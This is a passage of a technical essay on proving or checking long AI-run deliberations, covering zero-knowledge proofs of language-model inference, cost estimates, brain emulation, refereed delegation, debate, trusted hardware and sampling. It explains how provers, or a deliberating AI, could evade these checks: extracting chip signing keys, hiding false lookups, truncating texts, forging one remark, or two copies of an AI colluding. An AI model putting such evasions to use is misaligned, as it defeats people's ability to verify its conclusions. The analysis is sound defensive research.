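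A hash-based system with all of these protections still depends on collision resistance. Using 512-bit digests instead of 256-bit ones would make blind search infeasible even for a quantum computer, and would only double the size of each opening. Longer digests would not help if the AI had found a flaw in the hash function's design. To guard against that, the tree can use two unrelated hash functions and join their outputs to form each digest. A collision then requires the same two inputs to collide under both functions, so the combination is at least as hard to break as the stronger of the two.

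## Proofs of language-model computation

A panel of language models and depth-limited HCH both consist of many runs of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. The first system to prove such runs for large models was zkLLM, in 2024. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that zkLLM took close to 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Newer systems are many times faster and cover more of a model's computation.

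A transformer represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by large matrices of weights, mixes in information from earlier tokens (a step called *attention*), and applies a few nonlinear functions such as exponentials. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software uses the scores to pick the next token. A prover has to express all of these steps as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime.

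### An exact function in place of floating-point arithmetic

Models normally compute with floating-point numbers, which keep only a few significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics card may change the order from one run to the next. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that models can answer the same question differently even at temperature 0, where they always choose the highest-scoring token.

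A tiny difference can flip a close choice between two tokens, and all later tokens then depend on the changed one. If P behaves like this, the statement "P on input x outputs y" has no definite truth value.

Sable, which Solberg released in November 2026, replaces the model with an integer function. The weights and the numbers they are multiplied by become integers from −127 to 127. Each row and column has a power-of-two scale, so the program can add the products exactly and rescale once at the end. In an ordinary layer, these sums stay below 2^29 (about 537 million), well below Sable's prime of about 2.1 billion.

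Rescaling involves rounding, which a cheating prover can exploit. To show that 29 divided by 4 rounds to 7, the prover shows that 29 + 2 − 4·7, which is 3, lies between 0 and 3. In ordinary arithmetic, no other whole number passes this test, but modulo 97, 32 also passes because 29 + 2 − 4·32 is −97, which equals 0. Sable therefore also requires the prover to show that the quotient is small.

### Matrix products

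Suppose the prover multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and reports a product with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and the check goes like this:

1. Blend the rows of the first matrix with weights 1 − 2 = −1 and 2. This gives −(1, 2) + 2·(3, 4) = (5, 6).
2. Blend the columns of the second matrix with weights 1 − 3 = −2 and 3. This gives −2·(5, 7) + 3·(6, 8) = (8, 10).
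3. Blend the reported product in both ways. This gives 2·19 − 3·22 − 4·43 + 6·50 = 100.
4. Multiply the two blended lists entry by entry and add. This gives 5·8 + 6·10 = 100, which matches.

If the prover had reported 51 instead of 50, step 3 would have given 106. The blends are values of the matrices' low-degree extensions at random points, so in a large field a false product almost never passes. In a real model, the sum in step 4 has thousands of terms, and the prover uses the sumcheck protocol to prove its value.

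The prover saves a great deal of work this way. Solberg tested Sable most fully on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B. For a text of 4,096 tokens, one of the model's largest matrix products is a 4,096 × 5,120 matrix times a 5,120 × 27,648 matrix. Computing it takes about 5.8 × 10^11 multiplications, while the sumcheck prover's work grows with the number of entries in the two matrices, about 1.6 × 10^8. Matrix products take up most of an ordinary run, but proving them takes fairly little work.

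Each of these checks leaves a claim about the values that were multiplied, which the verifier checks next. As in GKR, the checks run backward from the output until the only claims left are about the text and the weights.

### Tables for everything else

Exponentials and similar functions have no short polynomial form. The designers instead publish a table that lists every allowed input with its output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is a row of the table. Little accuracy is lost if the table is fine enough. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) used tables of 65,536 rows in small models and measured an average error of 0.026% for GELU, one such function. The effect on the models' predictions was too small to measure.

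Sable checks its lookups with a method called LogUp, which turns each one into a fraction. If a run looks up the values 3, 3 and 5, the prover reports that it used row 3 twice and row 5 once, and the verifier tests this equation at a random Z:

> 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) = 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5)

The left side comes from the run and the right side from the table. A value that is not in the table, such as 6, would add 1/(Z − 6) to the left side, and no row could supply a matching term on the right. (For the many functions that pair an input with an output, random multipliers first combine the two into one number.)

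However, a prover can hide a wrong value if the number of times it is used equals the prime. Modulo 97, for example, using the same wrong value 97 times adds 97/(Z − 6), which is 0. A run of Qwen2.5-32B on 16,384 tokens needs about 7 × 10^11 lookups, over 300 times Sable's prime, so a prover could repeat a wrong value often enough to hide it. Sable prevents this by splitting the lookups into chunks of at most about a billion and counting each chunk separately.

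Lookup tables can also enforce rules. In attention, the model scores a token against each earlier token. The prover subtracts each score from the largest one and looks up the corresponding exponential. The table has no rows for negative inputs, so if the prover claims that a smaller score is the largest, at least one lookup will fail.

### Fixing the weights, the random numbers and the ending

The prover commits to the weights with a Merkle tree. Anyone with a published copy of an open-weight model can recompute the root, and Solberg warns that the verifier must never accept the root or the digest of the tables from the prover. The root can serve as the digest of the person-model in P. It identifies one exact file but is not evidence of what the file contains, since even a file of zeros has a root.

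Models usually choose tokens at random, favoring those with high scores. Suppose three candidates have whole-number weights 5, 3 and 2, and the random number, drawn from 0 to 9, is 6. The first candidate is assigned 0 to 4 and the second 5 to 7, so the prover can justify only the second. Sable derives the random numbers by hashing the commitment to the model's weights, the prompt, the settings and a number chosen by the verifier. The prover could still refuse to answer until it gets a number it likes, so Solberg suggests counting refusals.

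The prover also has to show that the text ended legitimately, either because the model produced an end marker or because the text reached the length limit. Otherwise every opening portion of a valid text would also be valid, and someone could end a deliberation just before a participant raised an objection.

The prover can check all the tokens at once, even though the model wrote them one by one. Each token depends only on earlier ones, and the finished text contains all of them, so a single pass over the text reproduces every score. If the finished text is part of the statement, the panel's circuit only needs to be as deep as the computation for one token, about 10,000 layers instead of 2 × 10^8. This removes much of the difficulty that long conversations cause for GKR.

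### Sable's results

Sable proves all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B on a text of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, using one graphics card. At public rental prices this costs 6.4 cents. A text of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds, while four separate texts of 4,096 tokens take 253 seconds in total. The long text is slower because each token attends to all the earlier ones, so the attention work grows with the square of the length. Many short answers, as in HCH, are therefore faster to prove than one long conversation with the same number of tokens.

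Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model on the same tokens in Solberg's own engine. The run therefore takes about two seconds, which is only possible if the engine processes a finished text in one pass. Generating the text token by token takes much longer, so the relative slowdown would be smaller for a prover that also has to conduct the deliberation.

The proof is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Rerunning the model would take about 2.6 × 10^14 operations, or about 44 minutes on a laptop that performs 10^11 operations per second. The laptop would also need room for about 32 gigabytes of weights. Checking the proof is roughly 140 times faster, which is a modest speedup for a succinct argument. Someone who can rent the prover's model of graphics card, and trusts the rental company, could rerun the model on the text in a couple of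 seconds.

Recursion would shrink the proof, but the recursive proof would have to cover the verifier's hashing. Solberg cut that hashing from 17.8 million to 4.2 million applications of BLAKE3. In Sable's proof system, proving the equations for one application takes 2.8 microseconds, so proving all 4.2 million would add about 12 seconds. Solberg has built this component but not the rest of the recursive proof.

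Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, but this matters little for an open-weight panel that publishes its transcript. A bigger limitation is that its integer function is undefined on inputs where an intermediate value leaves its permitted range. An honest prover has to stop on these inputs. With open weights, anyone can confirm that the stop was genuine, but P still needs a rule for handling a deliberation that stops partway through, for example in year 400.

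### FlashProve, DeepProve and zkAgent

FlashProve's commercial purpose is to let a provider commit to a model and prove that the model produced each reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes users who cannot tell whether a reply came from the model they asked for, a cheaper substitute, or an attacker who altered the text on the way.

Anthropic and its collaborators tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion per token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one H100 graphics card proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and a single processor thread checks it in about 21 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16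 million requests. The release also includes a slower verifier, written in Lean and proven to accept only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof.

FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, so a company could use them for a panel of closed models without publishing the models' weights. But the proofs' limited coverage is a problem for deliberation. According to Solberg, the default proof checks only that one particular token is the model's top choice after a window of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling or detect when someone has cut a reply short.

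*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole generated text, but for much smaller models. It reports speeds of 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 86 for Gemma 3 (270 million). Checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute.

zkAgent goes furthest in coverage. It proves the complete transcript of an agent, a language model that calls on outside tools, in one pass. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *zkAgent*, attach a smaller proof to each tool call. If the tool is a program, this proof shows that the program ran correctly. If it is a website, the proof shows that the site really sent the data over an encrypted connection. On GPT-2 with a 512-token transcript, proving takes 0.40 seconds per token, and Xia and colleagues note that a later version brings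 this down to about 0.30. A session with a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds to prove and 0.28 seconds to check.

With this method, ten simulated people could use a search engine or a calculator during a deliberation, and the public could be sure that the AI had not invented the results, though not that a website's information was correct. GPT-2, which dates from 2019, can hardly sustain an argument for a page, so its conclusions would be of little use.

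| System | Largest model tested | What a proof covers | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | Whole reply, including sampling and the ending | 44 | One graphics card |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion active | One token by default | 110 | One graphics card |
| DeepProve | 270 million | Whole reply | 1.4 | Processor server |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | Whole transcript, including tool calls | 2.5 to 3.3 | Processor server |

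The speeds do not show which system is faster. FlashProve's 110 tokens per second counts the tokens that the model reads, although by default the proof certifies only one choice. FlashProve also works on batches of 24 short windows, and its model uses about half as many parameters per token as the one in Sable's main test. Solberg calculates that the two systems take about the same time per active parameter and token, but Sable takes 6 to 11 times as long by this measure when it proves a model that, like Maverick, uses only some of its parameters at a time.

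The slowdown factors also have different baselines. FlashProve's proving takes 72 to 94 times as long per graphics card as running the model on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used and heavily optimized program. Sable's factor of 41 to 50 is relative to its own integer engine, and would be higher relative to vLLM if vLLM ran Qwen2.5-32B faster than that engine does. Xia and colleagues give a similar warning about their table of published performance figures, because the systems also differ in their security levels and in how coarsely they round.

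### Where the overhead comes from

Proving is dozens of times slower than running the model, and if matrix products take little computation to prove, the slowdown must come from something else. Xia and colleagues traced it to four sources and measured six provers to see which sources matter in practice.

Field arithmetic is slow on hardware built for AI. Graphics cards have special circuits for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but provers work with numbers of 31 to 64 bits, or about 256 bits in elliptic-curve systems. Until very recently, provers did not use the special circuits.

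The **witness**, the full set of intermediate values that the prover must account for, is far larger than the model. For Qwen2.5-32B on 16,384 tokens, Sable's trace has about 6 × 10^11 numbers, or nearly 20 for every weight. At four bytes each, they would fill 2.4 terabytes. An ordinary run discards most of these values after one use, but a prover has to justify each one. In Sable, a single rounding operation usually adds one number to the witness and requires two lookups.

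Commitments must cover all of this data. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based scheme that took 463 seconds on a powerful processor to commit to and prove a single polynomial with 2^28 coefficients (about 1.1 gigabytes).

Memory is often the first limit a prover hits. Xia and colleagues' proof of a training step for a 13-billion-parameter model did not fit on a card with 40 gigabytes of memory, but it ran on one with 80. Sable saves memory by making two passes over the model, keeping only one layer's witness at a time and recomputing values it has no room to store. This requires more arithmetic.

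None of the four is always the largest. When Xia and colleagues lengthened the input of a training step from 64 to 2,048 tokens, the work of opening the commitments to the fixed weights hardly changed, while the work on intermediate values grew. For a long deliberation, engineers would therefore gain more by reducing the work on intermediate values. Hardware designers have mostly focused on other problems. Of 20 accelerators that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had been tried on any machine-learning task, and all three on image-style networks rather than language models.

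### How far the proved model differs from the original

Sable's proof covers only the integer function, so a valid proof can certify a text that the original floating-point model would never have produced.

On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If the positions were independent, the probability of agreement on 100 tokens in a row would be

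> 0.863^100 ≈ 4 × 10^−7,

or about 4 in 10 million. The first disagreement would typically come within the first ten tokens, and after that the two models would be continuing different texts.

The positions are not really independent, because disagreements should be concentrated where two tokens are nearly tied. A model's own writing probably contains fewer near-ties than Wikipedia does. But even with 99% agreement at each position, the chance of matching for 1,000 tokens, the length of one statement in the panel, would be about 4 in 100,000. FlashProve's integer version of Maverick disagrees with the original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another, so its output would also diverge quickly. The proof therefore covers a different deliberator from the model people have been talking to.

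It may be just as good. Two people can reach the same conclusion in different words, and the integer models do nearly as well as the originals on standard tests. Solberg ran two newer models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The integer versions came within 1.6 points of the originals on the first and 1.7 on the second. (Solberg measured the 86.3% on Qwen2.5-32B, so the two results describe different models.)

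These tests give good evidence that the integer version preserves the original model's competence, but weaker evidence that it preserves the model's moral judgment. Different lines of reasoning about an arithmetic problem tend to reach the same answer. They may not on a moral dilemma where the model's verdict varies between runs, so small changes in the probability of each verdict might decide the result. If the original endorsed a conclusion in 55% of runs and the integer version in 45%, a majority vote over many runs would come out the other way, and neither MMLU nor GSM8K would reveal this. Running both versions on the same few hundred dilemmas would test for such differences with little compute.

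Better engineering can narrow the difference. Solberg traces about a third of Qwen2.5-32B's loss in predictive accuracy to the 8-bit numbers used to compare tokens in attention. Choosing the scales of those numbers more carefully removed 53% of the loss in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23% in Qwen3-32B, without making proofs take more computation.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects to any integer substitute for a floating-point model, because a company that serves the original model will sometimes give an honest answer that differs from the integer version's and so cannot be proved. Song's system leaves the original model running and checks a random sample of its steps, accepting any result within a rounding tolerance. This suits a company with millions of customers better than it suits a deliberation, because with a tolerance P and x no longer determine y, and a prover could use the tolerance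 to change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen.

For a deliberation, it is simpler to write the integer model into P from the start and have the prover run only that model. The proof then certifies exactly the deliberator that P specifies. But people lose some of their evidence about that deliberator, because any tests of honesty or moral judgment were done on the original, slightly different model and would have to be repeated.

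## What proving a long deliberation would cost

Sable proves a few thousand tokens at a time, and a deliberation that people would defer to would be far longer. A simple formula gives the cost of proving it:

> cost of the proof = C × k + N × r

C is the cost of running P once, and the *prover overhead*, k, is the cost of producing a proof divided by C. If the prover splits the run into pieces, N is the number of pieces and r is the cost of merging one piece's proof into a single recursive proof. Running P costs another C, which adds little when k is 50.

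### A billion tokens from a panel of language models

Suppose a panel running on Qwen2.5-32B produces a billion tokens of text, and the prover cuts it into pieces that Sable can handle. At 200 tokens a minute, roughly the speed of speech, one person would need 83,000 hours to say that much, or about 40 years of full-time work. The table applies Solberg's measurements for one graphics card, rented at $2.50 an hour.

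| What one proof covers | Proofs | Proving time | Cost | Total size | Checking time on one core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text of 4,096 tokens | 244,141 | 261 GPU-days | $16,000 | 31 TiB | 54 days |
| Four texts of 4,096 tokens | 61,036 | 179 GPU-days | $11,000 | 14 TiB | 19 days |
| One text of 16,384 tokens | 61,036 | 281 GPU-days | $17,000 | 20 TiB | 28 days |

A GPU-day is one graphics card working for one day. Once the record exists, the prover can work on all the pieces at once, so 261 cards could finish the first row in a day. Proving four texts together takes about a third less GPU time than proving them separately, because the texts share the work on the model's weights.

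The price is low for a decision about humanity's future, but the proofs are long. Without recursion, the laptop's owner would have to download 31 TiB and keep a processor core busy for 54 days to check them. Solberg estimates that the first layer of recursion would add about 10% to the proving work, which here means 26 GPU-days and $1,600, but most of it has not been built yet. Sable's security margin allows four layers, enough to reduce 244,141 proofs to one if each layer merges 23 proofs at a time.

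Writing the text could take longer than proving it. Solberg's engine writes 27.5 tokens per second when it handles one conversation, so a billion tokens would take 421 days. Extra cards would speed up the proving much more than the conversation, because each token depends on the one before it. With 32 conversations at once, the same card writes 428.5 tokens per second and reaches a combined billion in 27 days.

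The table leaves out the cost of linking the pieces. The model has no access to text from before the piece it is processing, so a piece that continues a discussion has to begin with older material, such as a summary and the latest remarks. If half of every piece repeats older text, a billion new tokens take twice as many proofs, and the cost in the first row rises to about $31,000. Even then, a participant starts each piece with only about 1,500 words of earlier discussion.

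Someone also has to check that each piece opens with the material P prescribes and not a doctored summary. If the record is public, an ordinary computer can check this by running P's script over a few gigabytes of text. To include the check in the recursive proof, the prover could use a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves ordinary programs instruction by instruction. In 2025, developers of these machines reported speeds on the order of ten million instructions per second on a high-end graphics card. At that speed, a script that needs 1,000 instructions per token would take about 28 hours to prove for a billion tokens.

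Ten people who each talked for an hour a day would produce about 44 billion tokens in a thousand years. Proving a language-model version of their discussion would cost around $700,000 at the rates in the first row. That estimate covers only what they say aloud, not the thinking that simulated brains would also do.

### Ten emulated people for a thousand years

A *brain emulation* is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings as well as its behavior. If each of the ten people takes 10^15 operations per second, the whole simulation takes

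> 10 people × 3.16 × 10^10 seconds × 10^15 operations per second ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations.

With an overhead of 50, the proof takes about 1.6 × 10^28.

The simulation alone needs fewer operations than an AI company has already used to train a single model. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for Grok 4 (released in July 2025), took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 operations, a third of what the proof needs.

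Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's data center in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. If that training took 2 × 10^25 operations, the site could perform the arithmetic for the simulation in three weeks and for the proof in just under three years. Lee expects a larger Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, it could do the arithmetic for the proof in less than four months. At Sable's price per operation, the proof would cost almost $80 billion.

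All of this depends on two doubtful assumptions: that 10^15 operations per second are enough to simulate a brain, and that the simulation is as easy to prove as a language model's computation.

### How much computation a brain needs

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimate that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second, depending on how much biological detail the emulation includes. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) still consider the requirements radically uncertain, because nobody knows which details a faithful emulation needs.

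Their figures for single neurons show that part of the range comes from how detailed the neuron model is. The simplest common model takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, or between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 operations per second for 86 billion neurons. A model that tracks the channels through which ions enter and leave the cell can take over 1,000 operations per millisecond, or nearly 10^17 per second for all the neurons. Synapses, the connections between neurons, add to these totals and often account for most of the computation.

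The figure of 10^15 operations per second comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's figure, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, give or take a factor of ten.

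| Operations per second per brain | Source of the figure | Simulation | Proof with k = 50 | Proof with k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 |
| 10^15 | More likely than not enough, in Carlsmith's view | 3 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^29 |
| 10^17 | High end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 3 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 |
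| 10^21 | Less than a 10% chance of needing more, in Carlsmith's view | 3 × 10^32 | 1.6 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^35 |
| 10^30 | Sandberg and Bostrom's upper figure | 3 × 10^41 | 1.6 × 10^43 | 3 × 10^44 |

At 10^17 operations per second and an overhead of 50, the Wisconsin site would need about 30 years for the proof.

The lower rows are probably more relevant to the volunteers than Carlsmith's best guess. Carlsmith asked what it takes to match human performance, not to copy a particular person, and a simulation with a volunteer's abilities but someone else's values would be useless here. The two scenarios that Zanichelli and colleagues work out in detail also omit lasting changes in the synapses, so the emulated people could not form new memories of their discussions, whether from the day before or 400 years earlier.

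### Why a brain would be harder to prove than a language model

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical overhead of succinct arguments at a factor of 1,000 or more. Sable's overhead is much lower because most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix products, which take little computation to prove when the same weights apply to thousands of tokens.

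A brain emulation might allow part of this saving. After the run, the prover has a record of when every neuron fired, so it could treat thousands of successive moments as a single matrix product if the strengths of the synapses never changed. But learning changes them, and a thousand years of reflection would be pointless without learning. The prover would have to handle the changes separately, and the overhead depends on how often they happen.

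A general-purpose proving machine would be far too slow for this job. At ten million instructions per second, one graphics card would take about a trillion years to prove 3 × 10^26 instructions. The same card can run the simulation without proving it at around 10^14 operations per second, so proving is about ten million times slower. The factor is much smaller if proving is compared with running on an ordinary processor core, which executes a few billion instructions per second. Even if these machines became a hundred times faster, the proof would take about ten billion card-years. They are fast enough for the script that links pieces of text, but an emulation would need a prover built around its particular model of neurons, as Sable is built around transformers.

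### Memory

Memory, which a count of operations leaves out, may be the harder problem. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that a brain stores about 10^15 bytes, mostly in the strengths of its synapses. The ten people would then need 10 petabytes of working memory, nearly twice the 5.4 petabytes in El Capitan, one of the world's largest supercomputers. About 100 graphics cards could do the simulation's arithmetic in real time, but holding its memory would take more than 100,000 cards of the kind that Solberg used.

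The prover has to commit to this memory as it changes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulations typically update all neurons and synapses every 0.1 milliseconds. A thousand years would take 3 × 10^14 such updates. Committing to all 10 petabytes after each one would cover 3 × 10^30 bytes, a hundred thousand times the number of operations in the simulation. The estimate of 10^15 operations per second is therefore realistic only if the program updates just the parts of the brain that receive a signal. The prover could then commit to just the changes, and save the full state only occasionally.

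Saving the full state once per simulated year would fill 500,000 drives of 20 terabytes each by the end. Recursion lets the prover delete old checkpoints, but a prover that works on many years in parallel must keep each checkpoint until it has proved the following year. Language models avoid most of this storage because their weights stay fixed and only text passes from one piece of the discussion to the next.

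Moving data also limits the speed. To finish a thousand simulated years in ten real ones, the computer has to run 100 times faster than real time, which leaves one microsecond for each update. Light travels 300 meters in a microsecond, so a signal could barely cross a large data center before the next update. More machines can speed up the proof, but they can't start proving a simulated year until the simulation reaches it.

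### Running the procedure again

People can check a deliberation with much less computation if they are willing to trust someone besides the mathematicians. If proving P takes 50 times as much computation as running it, fifty independent parties could each rerun P with the computation needed for one proof.

Rerunning is especially fast for language models, because a checker can process the finished text in a single pass. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) found in *VeriLLM* that this takes about 1% of the original generation time. Solberg's engine needs about 1.3 seconds to read 4,096 tokens, so one card could recheck the billion-token record in under four days, for about $220.

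The laptop's owner then has to trust whoever did the rerun. VeriLLM reduces this to trusting that at least one checker is honest. The original operator commits to its intermediate results, and a checker who finds a mismatch can demonstrate it publicly. Wang and colleagues also worry about lazy checkers, who could approve every result without looking and nearly always be right. Checkers must therefore commit to their own intermediate results and reveal a random selection of them, and those who cannot lose a deposit.

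Lazy checkers are less of a concern when the whole future is at stake, since many people would badly want to find a mistake. But if the deliberation uses emulated people, few parties could afford to rerun it, and each would need a copy of the volunteers' brain scans.

### Two provers and a referee

In *refereed delegation*, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed in 2011, two parties run P and a weak referee settles any disagreement. Suppose two governments run the thousand-year simulation and report different conclusions. The laptop's owner can find out which report is false:

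1. Ask both governments for a digest of the simulation's state at the halfway point.
2. If the digests match, look for the error in the second half. If they differ, look in the first half.
3. Keep halving until the governments agree on the state before a single step and disagree on the state after it.
4. Have them open the few memory values which that step uses, and compute the step.

Suppose a toy program starts from 3 and repeatedly replaces s with s² + 1 modulo 97. One party says that the result after four steps is 96, and the other says 50. Both report 4 after two steps and 17 after three. The referee computes the fourth step, 17² + 1 = 290, which is 96 modulo 97, so the party that said 50 lied.

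A run of 3 × 10^26 steps takes about 88 rounds of halving. With two 32-byte digests per round, the governments send about 6 kilobytes, plus a few more to open the memory values. A government that saved no checkpoints must repeat half of the run for the first round, a quarter for the second, and so on, which adds up to at most one more run. The two governments together therefore use at most about 4C of computation, compared with 50C for a proof.

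Anchuri and colleagues give a version of this protocol for AI models and note that Arbitrum and Optimism, two systems that extend the Ethereum blockchain, settle disputes the same way. Verde, another system for machine learning, narrows the dispute to one operation in the model, such as a single attention head, and recomputes only that. The arithmetic has to be exact, because otherwise two honest parties could disagree just because their graphics cards round differently.

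At least one of the two parties must be honest, and the digests must be collision-resistant. If both parties report the same false y, the referee sees no dispute and accepts it. Two copies of one AI would therefore be a bad choice, and two rival governments would be better. The organizers could also publish y and give anyone a few years to challenge it. One honest challenger is enough, even if everyone else insists that y is correct, but that challenger must be able to perform 3 × 10^26 operations.

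### Debates that consult human judgment

A referee can settle a dispute only over a step it can compute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) extends this way of settling disputes to procedures in which some steps are human judgments. Two AIs debate the procedure's outcome. One lays out the steps, including the answers that people would give, and the other attacks a step it considers false. The judge examines only that step, asking a person if necessary.

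Suppose P is meant to follow what the living Hugh would say in the depth-limited HCH with 111 million calls. A debater who thinks the model has misrepresented Hugh in one of those calls can point to it, and the judge can ask Hugh the question from that call.

A "doubly efficient" debate limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The judge consults people only a few times, however long the procedure is. The honest debater's work grows only polynomially with the length of the procedure, even if the opponent can do exponentially more. In the original 2018 version of AI debate, the honest debater might have needed to do exponential work too.

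People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the debaters argue over how likely each answer is. A small error in these probabilities must not change the outcome much. Chen, Kalai and Xi's protocols for a single prover require something similar, but their verifier has to repeat a whole sample of the questions because no opponent points out the error.

The public must trust that one debater is honest and able to find the false step, and that the judge will decide that step correctly. When the dispute is about a computer program, an honest debater can always find the false step by comparing the opponent's record with its own run. Settling the dispute is harder when the step is whether a thoughtful person would find an argument convincing, because the person who answers that question may be mistaken.

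### Trusted hardware

Some processors can sign a statement that they ran a particular program on a particular input. This adds very little computation compared with a proof. Song points out that relying on the signature means trusting the maker's master keys, the chip's built-in software, and its resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets by measuring signals such as timing or power use. Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)*, mention that four vulnerabilities in Intel's SGX, a well-known version of this technology, became public in 2024 alone.

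A company renting out servers may have little reason to attack its own chips. The deliberating AI would physically control perhaps 100,000 chips for years, and it might be better at finding flaws in them than the engineers who designed them. If it extracted one signing key, it could sign any conclusion. Repairing the flaw later would not show which earlier signatures were genuine.

### Random sampling

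Checking a small random part of the run needs the least computation of these methods after trusted hardware, but it is the least suitable. It works elsewhere, as in FlashProve-Next, Song's system for commercial language models, because it is very likely to catch a provider that cheats on a large share of the computation. By default, FlashProve-Next checks 315 random samples, 105 from each of three pools. If half the computation in a pool is bad, all 105 samples miss it with probability 2^−105. A provider that makes 2^64 attempts to get a lucky selection still has less than a 2^−40 chance of success. Catching a provider that cheats on 10% of the computation takes 2,073 samples.

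A company that cheats to save money has to cheat on a large part of the work, or it saves nothing. Someone who wants to change the outcome of a deliberation may need to alter only one remark. If one block in a million is false, 315 samples find it with probability

> 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^315 ≈ 0.03%.

A 99% chance of finding a single incorrect block requires checking 990,000 of the million blocks. Song says FlashProve-Next does not try to prevent small changes to the output, and at its default settings a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every reply.

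The false block might be a forged argument in year 3 that persuades the other nine participants. Everything they say afterward follows correctly from what they heard, so every later block passes inspection. The raw record lacks the polynomial encoding that makes one false step visible almost everywhere in a succinct proof, so sampling the record catches the forgery only if it picks that block.

Choosing samples more carefully helps only partly. Anchuri and colleagues found that errors in a neural network's record tend to show up only in its later layers, so testing random neurons often misses them. Their verifier follows a random path from the output back to the input and checks every neuron along it. The prover's work takes milliseconds instead of minutes, and in tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the method reliably detected when a provider had substituted a very different model.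 But a path covers only a tiny part of a long discussion, so it could easily miss one forged remark.

Dallachiesa and colleagues distinguish lazy operators, who skip work, from adversarial ones, who may do all the work and then report a different result. Their main defense against adversarial operators is to rerun the whole task with some probability. This makes sense for a service that handles thousands of similar tasks, because an operator who cheats regularly will eventually be caught. But a deliberation about humanity's future might happen only once, and if the chance of a rerun is 50%, a false conclusion has a 50% chance of being accepted.

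Sampling becomes useful if the designers have enough computing power to run many separate deliberations. Suppose 1,000 independent panels consider the same question and vote 600 to 400. A cheater would have to falsify more than 100 panels to reverse the result, and rerunning 50 panels chosen at random would expose at least one falsified panel with a probability of more than 99%. The reruns add only 5% to the computation, but sampling fails if the honest vote is close, and simulating 1,000 separate panels of ten people would take 1,000 times as much computation as simulating one.

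| Method | Extra computation | What people must trust | Finds one altered step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succinct proof | 40C to 1,000C or more | The cryptographic assumptions, the circuit and the checking software | Yes |
| Rerun | C per checker, much less for a finished text | At least one checker | Yes |
| Refereed delegation | C for the second prover, up to 2C more in a dispute | One of the two provers, and the hash function | Yes, if the honest prover objects |
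| Doubly-efficient debate | Somewhat more than C per debater, and a few human judgments | One debater, and the judge's decision on the disputed step | Yes, if the honest debater finds it |
| Trusted hardware | Very little | The chip maker, and the security of every chip | Yes, while the chips remain secure |
| Random sampling | The sampled share of C | That any cheating is widespread | Almost never |

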